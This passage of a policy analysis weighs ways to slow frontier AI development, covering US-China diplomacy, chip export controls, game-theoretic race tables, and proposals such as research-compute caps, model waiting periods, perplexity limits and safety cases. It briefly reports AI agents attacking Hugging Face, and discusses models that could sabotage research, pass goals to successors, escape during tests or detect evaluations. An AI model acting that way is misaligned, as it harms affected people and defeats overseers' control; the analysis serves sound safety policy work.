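Voters seem to favour caution. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Rodriguez (2026) most likely had this poll in mind when saying on a podcast that two thirds of Americans "across the political spectrum" think AI is moving too fast. That phrase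 slightly overstates the agreement between parties. An Economist/YouGov poll put the share at 71%, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Still, people can think AI is moving too fast and not want their country to slow down alone. Two thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Few thought either party was better on the issue, so neither has an obvious electoral reason to take it up.

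### What the governments have said

On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed the US led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said he didn't want to share that lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days earlier, he told the United Nations that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI, as Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He opposed global rules again in November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

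Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of this would slow American developers, so it doesn't contradict Trump's refusal to slow AI development.

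China's account of the dialogue is more modest. Its commerce ministry said that the first session took place within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, so it is a good guide to what Beijing wants people to hear. The White House said that both governments had agreed to say "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

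China has regulated public AI services since 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exempt generative AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could build a dangerous model for internal use without breaking the rules.

The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Even then, a government can't warn the other about an incident before it knows about it, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A warning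 could keep such an accident from looking like a deliberate attack, but it could easily come too late to limit the damage.

Burnham wants a broader agreement. In September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles. At the end of November he called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and the public benefits. He warned specifically about AI that improves itself without human control.

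None of the guardrails limits how fast AI is developed, and leaders wouldn't agree the compact until the G20 summit in Manchester in late November 2027. If the earliest forecasts of automated AI research are right, that could be too late. Britain also has limited leverage. It has threatened AI companies with legislation if they don't give it full visibility of new models, but it depends on American companies for access to those models. A former minister, Darren Jones, suggested to Hughes that this is partly why Britain wants to stay close to the US. Britain, the US and China didn't join a call by more than 20 mostly European leaders for binding safety measures, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

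Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used four times that much in 2024. These powers depend on companies wanting European customers. The Commission can make a dangerous model less profitable by keeping it out of Europe, but it can't simply order a developer in California to stop training one.

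### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China is close behind and would keep going. They say it would overtake the US, and its authoritarian government would gain military and economic advantages. They add that the world would be no safer, because companies that Washington can't regulate would still build a dangerous system. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks the US has room to go more slowly.

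It is unclear whether China would keep going. Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". If he is right, China might accept a slowdown that applied to both countries, since the country that is behind has more to gain from a freeze. But Xi's calls for human control don't commit China to slowing down, and China may want restraint mainly for its rivals.

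How much the US would lose by slowing down depends on its lead over China. Trump puts that lead at a year or more, Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months, and the benchmark gap to the best open-weight models is about four months. If both countries now advance at the same speed and China doesn't slow down, the US would give up six months of its lead by going at half speed for a year, or twelve months by stopping for a year.

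| US lead at the start | What the US does for a year | Position if China never slows down | Position if China goes at half speed once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Half speed | China 2 months ahead | Level |
| 4 months | Full stop | China 8 months ahead | China 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | Half speed | US 6 months ahead | US 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | Full stop | Level | Level |

The larger the US lead over China, the longer the US could slow down without losing it, though Trump uses the lead as a reason not to slow down. If the US had a year's lead and stopped for a year, the two countries would be level. The US may be able to slow down more than the table suggests without losing its lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and Chinese developers haven't sped up in the same way, halving American speed would only stop the lead from growing.

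This reply fails if the American lead is closer to four months than twelve, or if the slowdown lasts much longer than planned. It also fails if China steals the best American models, because China could then catch up in days. And a small lead could matter far more than usual if the first country to automate AI research then pulled away from everyone else.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

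The last column of the table shows when this would matter. While China is behind, it can copy existing American models, so it may catch up just as fast. Once it draws level, it has nobody to copy and has to find the next improvement itself. thezvi makes a similar distinction and doubts that China would push the frontier forward by much. If he is right, the US might lose its lead in a slowdown without falling far behind. But if Chinese developers already make most of their progress independently, having nobody to copy would barely slow them as they passed the US.

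### Holding China back with chips

The US can also try to slow China's developers by limiting the chips they can buy. Amodei wants the US to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls slowed China's progress by a fifth, a four-month lead would be just enough for the US to go at half speed for a year and stay ahead. Nobody has measured whether the effect is that large.

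The Biden administration's rules presumed that officials would refuse licences to sell H200 chips to China. Trump reversed this in December 2025, and since January officials have considered each application separately. A laboratory in the US must test the chips before export, and sales to China can't exceed half of US sales. Esposito and Sergi cite reports in April that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, and others that Beijing would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. By November, Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times.

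Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule also covers some chips already abroad. A data centre may need a licence to start using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, according to Kasanmascheff's (2026) *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

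Some in Congress want to go further. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. According to thezvi, Amodei supports it, as well as the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms for exported chips.

Critics think export controls on chips help China in the long run. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and he sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

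The Huawei figures are less persuasive than the history. Beijing has its own reasons to discourage Nvidia purchases, so Huawei might have grown quickly without American controls. Its shipments less than doubled, while the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year. To keep its share of that total, Huawei would need each chip to be at least 1.3 times as powerful as a year earlier. But the satellite example shows how a control can work for a few years and then fail. That risk matters less to someone who expects dangerous AI by 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2040.

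Controls would also fail to protect the American lead if Chinese developers found enough algorithmic improvements to make up for missing chips, or if smuggling became common. Washington might relax the controls, too. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics. When asked about divisions in his administration before the Shenzhen summit, he said he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there".

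Controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. China said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. It has retaliated before, restricting rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The controls could instead make China more willing to negotiate if it thought the US would lift them in exchange for a joint slowdown, but Trump hasn't offered that.

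### When restraint pays for both sides

Suppose two states can each either restrain their AI developers or race. Being the only state with powerful AI is worth 10, while losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If both restrain their developers, each gets 8, because they share the benefits of AI and avoid most of the danger. If both race, each has a 40% chance of winning and there is a 20% chance of disaster, so each has an expected value of 4.

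| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If neither state can see what the other is doing, racing always looks better. A state that races gets 10 instead of 8 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 4 each, although they could have had 8 each if both had held back.

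Now suppose that each state has a probability *q* of discovering a secret race in time to join it on equal terms. A state that races secretly can then expect 10 − 6*q*, which is no better than 8 once *q* reaches one third. If the chance of discovery is three in four, the table becomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 5.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5.5, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

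Racing against a restrained rival no longer pays, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual racing can last too, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. How much trust a state needs depends on how well it can see. It should choose restraint if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least

2(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *q*)

A state with a 50% chance of discovering a secret race must be 67% confident in its rival. The required confidence falls to 29% if the chance of discovery is 75%, and to 11% if it is 90%. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust. But the state has to discover the race early, because it won't have time to catch up if the rival's system is already finished.

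### A prize, a threat or a trap

Some people think the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI could permanently dominate the others, and they would put different numbers in the table. If winning is worth 30 instead of 10, a 40% chance of winning is worth 12, more than the 8 from restraint. Both states would then race even if they could see everything the other did.

The US and China don't consistently behave as if they expect AI to decide the balance of power within a few years. If they expected that, the US would be unlikely to let China buy advanced chips in return for a quarter of the sale price, and China would be unlikely to hesitate to buy them. Both governments may be thinking about a longer and more ordinary competition for markets and influence, though officials in Washington clearly disagree with each other.

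Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, and could eventually bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are vulnerable enough for such threats to work, and recommend building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

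Suppose that, in the original table, sabotage would leave a discovered project worth 2 to its owner. A one-in-four chance of discovery and successful sabotage would then be enough to deter a lone racer. The threat of sabotage could therefore delay dangerous AI without any agreement, but only if each state knows what the other is building. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but a better algorithm is much easier, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to conceal its work or spread it over many sites.

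The threat must also be believable. A state might not bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a suspicion, especially if it can't say exactly when AI research becomes too dangerous to tolerate. If it did attack, it might start the war it was trying to prevent. And a successful attack might delay the work by only the couple of years it takes to build another large data centre, or less if the owner had spare computing power elsewhere.

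In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the stakes that motivate a race also make it self-defeating. If AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. A system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to prevent that. Even a successful project might concentrate so much power in a few hands that it undermined the democracy it was meant to protect. They therefore see the problem as mainly one of trust, since each state would prefer mutual restraint if it could be confident that the other would comply.

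If the prize is again worth 30, but war or loss of control is so likely that each racing state has only a 10% chance of ending up with it, mutual racing is worth 3 to each state, well below the 8 from restraint. But a state that thinks it could race secretly and safely would still be tempted by the full 30. If it expected only 3 once discovered, the chance of discovery would have to be above 81% to deter it. Restraint would hold without monitoring only if racing alone were dangerous too. With a one-in-four chance of success, for example, a lone race would be worth 7.5, slightly less than restraint.

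This argument seems right if its premises are right, but it will persuade only governments that accept its premises about the danger. A leader who expects his own side to keep control, and doubts that the other side would dare to attack, could accept the rest of the reasoning and race anyway. According to The Journal, Trump repeated at the UN in September that worries about AI were a "hoax", so he would presumably put the chance of disaster much lower than Burnham would.

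## Ways to slow development, and how much time each would buy

A company or government that wants to slow AI down has to choose what to limit. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a slowdown works only if developers put fewer resources, such as chips or labour, into AI research or get less out of them. The main proposals restrict computing power for research, the use of new models, a measured score, or the size of training runs.

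### Stopping, delaying one model, and pacing

Suppose a dangerous system is a year away at the present rate. If every developer stops for six months and then carries on as before, the system arrives six months late, and the delay would be the same if it were further away. If they all work at half speed instead, the system arrives a year late, and one that was two years away arrives two years late, because the delay grows for as long as the slowdown lasts.

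Delaying one model may buy little time. If a developer starts a training run six weeks late but keeps improving its methods in the meantime, the model will be slightly better when it arrives, and the next one could still arrive on time.

The heads of the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both want to pace AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that pacing means progressing more slowly than the company could, but not stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

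A full stop is easier to order, though. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require one today with almost no preparation, for instance by making companies use all their chips to serve customers. They see a stop as a stopgap until there are rules that would let training resume. During a stop, safety researchers can study only the models that already exist, while pacing gives them new models and more time to study each.

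### Capping the share of chips used for research

Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI Futures Project, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and then shift much of it away from making models more capable. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and with which model. It would convert the hours to a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals for an outside auditor to check.

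Capability research would include training stronger models, testing new algorithms, preparing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of this. Safety research would also count if it made models more capable, and serving a customer would count if the company later trained on the conversation.

In one example, a company uses about two thirds of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After the shift, it uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for customers. The share for detecting misuse rises from 4% to 11%, and so does the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities.

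Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research accelerates extremely fast, by a year. They call the estimate rough. It depends on how much the company was spending on capabilities before, how much research slows when it loses chips, and how soon the explosion would otherwise have come.

The formulas from earlier sections show how these combine. Going from 66% to 15% leaves 4.4 times less computing power for capabilities, which has two effects:

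- The largest training run the company can afford shrinks 4.4-fold. If effective compute was growing 15x a year, that costs about six and a half months of progress.
- Experiments shrink as well. In Greenblatt's formula, research then runs at 4.4^(−0.45), or 51%, of its old pace. Algorithms improve about 1.8x a year instead of 3x.

Together, these mean that 12 months of progress would take 23 months. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise have begun around the start of 2028. But a company that had been spending only 30% on capabilities would lose about five months instead of eleven.

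The true delay could be longer, because the AI agents that help with research run on the same capped chips. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post that models a tenfold cut, gives another reason. In its model, a developer can keep training the systems it already has. If a new design forced the developer to train from scratch, it would take ten times as long to regain its previous level.

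The delay could also be shorter, because the cap gives customers far more access to existing models. Some of them will be doing AI research, and a rival the rules don't cover could buy the models' answers to train its own model.

The cap weakens as a company grows. If a company's computing power grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's has, then after 13 months 15% of it will equal about 66% of what the company started with. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total computing power a company may use for internal research. That cap wouldn't loosen as the company grew, but someone would have to choose the number and defend it each year against companies with idle chips.

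A cap of this kind costs a company less than a pause does, because the company can sell the computing power it no longer uses for research. Computing power is scarce, so it should find buyers, but it gives up the better products that the research would have produced.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version, with at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for everything else, and the same formulas give a delay of about 20 months instead of 11. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so any company that passed off capability research as safety work would be giving it to competitors.

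Larsen and Dean say a year would most likely be too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something that lasts.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, but not before using it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this wait over time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his plan.

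Suppose a company needs 45 days to produce its next model with the newest one's help. A 14-day wait during which all work stopped would lengthen this cycle by about a third, to 59 days, and a 90-day wait would triple it to 135.

But staff would carry on with older models, and companies often have several training runs under way at once. The company would lose only the extra help the newest model would have given. If each model speeds up research by a fifth compared with the one before, the company spends the 14 days working at 83% of the speed it could have reached, and loses just over two days of research.

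| Waiting period | Cycle if all work stops | Cycle if each model speeds up research 1.2x | Cycle if each model speeds up research 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| 14 days | 59 days | 47 days | 52 days |
| 60 days | 105 days | 55 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 59 days | 90 days |
| 9 months | 315 days | 82 days | 150 days |

If each new model makes research 1.2 times faster, even a 90-day wait adds only about a third to the cycle, because the company can use models one or two generations old in the meantime. If each model doubles the pace of research, the same wait doubles the cycle. So a waiting period slows developers most when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when slowing them would be most useful. Waiting also matters more as cycles get shorter. If a cycle took five days and each model doubled the pace, a 14-day wait would more than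 double the cycle.

The nine-month row comes from a proposal by Lifland and colleagues, who would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training about nine months earlier. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, such a model would be about 10 points behind the newest, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lifland and colleagues think the rule would also delay when an AI system doing research becomes capable enough to sabotage that research or train its successor to share its own goals.

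A shorter wait also gives people a chance to examine a model before it takes part in developing the next one. But 14 days isn't long. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and couldn't read most of the transcripts.

Companies could get round a waiting period for new models, for example by improving an old model a little every week and calling each version an update. The exception for safety work is also hard to define, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

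*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, proposes a waiting period between a company's model releases. The wait might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, for a total of 42 weeks by the sixth release. But it applies only to public releases, and the company could still use its unreleased models for research, so it would slow the spread of dangerous AI much more than its creation.

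### Limiting a measured score

A limit on computing power has to guess how capable a model will be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would rather limit something closer to capability itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposes log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For a text of *N* tokens,

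log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
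| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but probably "transformative" |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year before the model that scored 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work would speed up enough to keep up. So he wants developers to agree on a score they won't pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for example by replacing the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

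Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit like this holds a model to the same score even if someone invents an algorithm that needs a third of the operations and so reaches that score sooner. A developer can also track the score during training and stop at the agreed point, whereas most tests for dangerous capabilities need a finished model.

Comparing companies is harder, because they cut text into different tokens. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total error of 120. The model that cuts the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.92, while the one that cuts it into 180 scores 0.67 and seems to have gone past Pachocki's window.

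This is easy to correct by dividing the error by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for both. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its test data and already used the same tokens, so it could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. thezvi, who quotes the announcement, wants every frontier developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company.

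The choice of text is a more serious problem. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on code, whatever its other abilities. A developer near the limit could also deliberately make its model slightly worse at the test text. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this would be easy to do while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees, but considers the measure harder to game than most alternatives. Secret test texts chosen by an outsider would help, because the developer wouldn't know which text to target.

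The most damaging objection is that log-perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2's score was only slightly lower than GPT-4's almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of the progress between the two models.

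Pachocki's account also makes it hard to know where to put a limit. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody knows whether dangerous ones would appear before a model reaches 0.70. No model can reach 0, because the next token is never fully predictable. As models get near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so limits at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

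Google DeepMind researchers add that a low perplexity score doesn't show that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. They are right, but this matters less for limiting the speed of AI development than for reviewing a product, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

It is unknown how long such a limit would delay development. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. The delay would last until better monitoring was built, which might take a few months or many years.

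On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, though these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Log-perplexity and other tests would help set the thresholds, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

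The other tests could fix the post-training problem if they measured finished models. But the proposal leaves the hardest choices open. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it doesn't set a first limit or specify what would happen to a company that broke it. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI says the standards should avoid penalising cautious developers and will always need some judgement. Rivals can rely less on standards that need more judgement.

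### Requiring a safety case first

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. An AI developer might have to argue, for instance, that its model can't do serious harm, that monitoring would catch any attempt, or that the model has no tendency to make one.

OpenAI now writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable, The Free Press Journal reports. Altman said the industry's older rules focused mostly on releasing finished models. Anthropic assesses risks before more powerful training runs, and its Responsible Scaling Officer has to sign off on them, according to Freedom Bunker.

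A rule requiring permission can delay either training or only internal use, depending on when it applies. If a company needs permission before training, it can't create the model until it has a convincing argument. It has to base that argument mostly on the behaviour of smaller models, which may be a poor guide because abilities can appear suddenly, as OpenAI found with mathematics. If the company needs permission only before internal use, it can test the actual model, but by then someone could steal the model, or it could escape during the tests.

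Lifland and colleagues consider a version of this the best option in principle. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is high, because a company that stayed at it would have an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year and a 21% chance within two. Keeping the chance to 1% per year would require a monthly limit of about 0.08%.

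The rule is attractive because companies could choose how to reduce the risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. With effective compute growing 15x a year, the switch would set them back about ten months, but they could keep working. Companies with good evidence of safety could go faster, so the rule wouldn't delay harmless systems.

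The length of the delay depends almost entirely on how much evidence the assessors demand. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a rule that required strong evidence would stop frontier development indefinitely, and a rule that let it continue would have to accept weak evidence. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the weaker standard, and assessors who disagreed would have few objective results to cite. Lifland and colleagues warn that relying on assessors' judgement also makes the system easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse.

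Safety cases should also get harder to write as models improve. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing or training them, and current alignment checks to become less reliable. This method could therefore restrict development more as models improve, unlike a fixed share of computing power, which restricts it less as companies buy more chips. But this depends on assessors admitting that their old tests no longer work.

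### Capping the size of training runs

A government could also forbid any training run above a certain number of operations. Existing laws and proposals mostly use such thresholds to decide who has to follow other rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, would apply testing and security duties to large developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that met these duties could still train models of any size.

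An actual cap on training compute would limit progress less each year, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. At the rates given earlier, 5x a year for training compute and 3x for algorithms, if training runs couldn't grow, a year's progress would take about 30 months, a delay of 18 months. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the delay falls to about 11 months.

The cap would stop progress completely only if it shrank as fast as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that improvement at about 3.5x a year, based on a comparison of two families of open models. At that rate, a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known run, would have to fall to 4 × 10²⁵ within two years. Meta used that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and many companies could now afford it. Each cut would make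 the cap apply to more developers and so make it harder to enforce.

A cap on individual training runs might speed up algorithmic progress. A company that can't use its new chips for a bigger run can use them for more experiments, or to run more AI agents that design experiments. It can also put more computing power into post-training, if the rule doesn't count that, or let the finished model reason for longer on each problem. A cap on all research computing power would avoid most of these effects.

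The post on the Effective Altruism Forum also argues that the popular ideas of taxing tokens, banning new data centres and pausing training runs for six months all have significant drawbacks, and that limiting internal research would be more effective and do less harm. A tax on tokens, for instance, falls on customers as well as researchers, and a ban on new data centres doesn't affect the chips a company already has.

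### Does delay only store up progress?

Critics of slowdowns worry that developers may keep buying chips and collecting ideas during one, and could then make years of progress at once when it ends. People would have less time to adapt to each new ability than if progress had been steady.

Suppose a cap holds training runs at one size for two years while available computing power grows 5x a year. When the cap ends, developers could train a model with 25 times as much computing power, a jump equal to about 14 months of normal progress. They wouldn't gain much from new algorithms, because they would already have used those in their capped models. Under a complete ban on training, they would also have two years of untested ideas.

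A limit on measured capability could let even more unused progress build up, since developers could keep improving their algorithms while they waited. Stein-Perlman makes this objection to Pachocki's plan and adds that if China stole those algorithms, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

Progress may indeed be faster after the limit ends, but even if developers caught up completely, they would only be where they would have been without it. A dangerous system would therefore arrive no sooner than it would have otherwise, unless the slowdown had changed something else, such as who was in the lead.

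Developers probably couldn't catch up at once, either. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Developers learn from each step which methods fail at a larger scale, and spare chips can't replace that experience. Investment also depends on AI progress, so some companies will buy fewer chips if they can't train larger models.

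That last reply is weaker for a cap on the share of computing power used for research, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. A company could raise that share from 15% back to 66% within days and immediately recover the six and a half months it had lost through smaller training runs, though it couldn't recover the lost experiments as quickly. Waiting periods leave very little progress to recover suddenly, because companies can use each model for research as soon as its wait ends.

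AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for how a ceiling will end, and possibly raising it gradually. In the example with 25 times as much computing power, the government could let the largest run grow tenfold a year while the available computing power grew fivefold, which would use up the backlog in 4.6 years. But AI Impacts also mentions that a court might strike down the ceiling, in which case developers could use the whole backlog at once.

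### How the methods compare

These estimates are for a system that developers would otherwise build in 12 months. They assume that every developer follows the rule, and use the same rough formulas as the examples.

| Method | What it limits | Likely delay | How developers could outgrow or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month stop | All capability research | 6 months, less any catching up | Collect chips and ideas for the restart |
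| 15% cap on capability research | Chips for training and experiments | About 11 months | Buy more chips, or relabel research |
| 14-day wait | Help from the newest model | 3 weeks to 4 months | Use older models, or call new ones updates |
| 90-day wait | Help from the newest model | 4 months to 2 years | Use older models, or call new ones updates |
| Log-perplexity limit | Quality of pretraining | Unknown, until monitoring improves | Put more effort into post-training |
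| Safety case before training | Runs without a convincing argument | From weeks to an indefinite stop | Persuade assessors to accept weaker evidence |
| Cap on training runs at today's size | Operations in one run | 11 to 18 months | Improve algorithms, or run more experiments |

The long delay for the cap on training runs is the least believable, because it assumes that extra chips for experiments wouldn't speed up algorithms. The upper figures for the waiting periods assume that all work stops during the wait, which is also unrealistic. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, followed by waits before deployment, and the estimates broadly support that ranking. The two also work well together, because a cap slows research even when AI contributes little to it, while a wait matters most if each new model starts to speed up research dramatically.

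Log-perplexity would be more useful as a warning than as the only limit. If a developer's score suddenly began to fall much faster, AI might have started to improve pretraining, and a government could respond by lowering the cap or lengthening the wait.

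## Checking and enforcing a slowdown

The delays in the last section's table assume that every developer follows the rule. Rivals can't confirm this by watching each other's products, which appear weeks or months after the models behind them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough lag makes cooperation break down, so somebody has to be able to check models before they are released.

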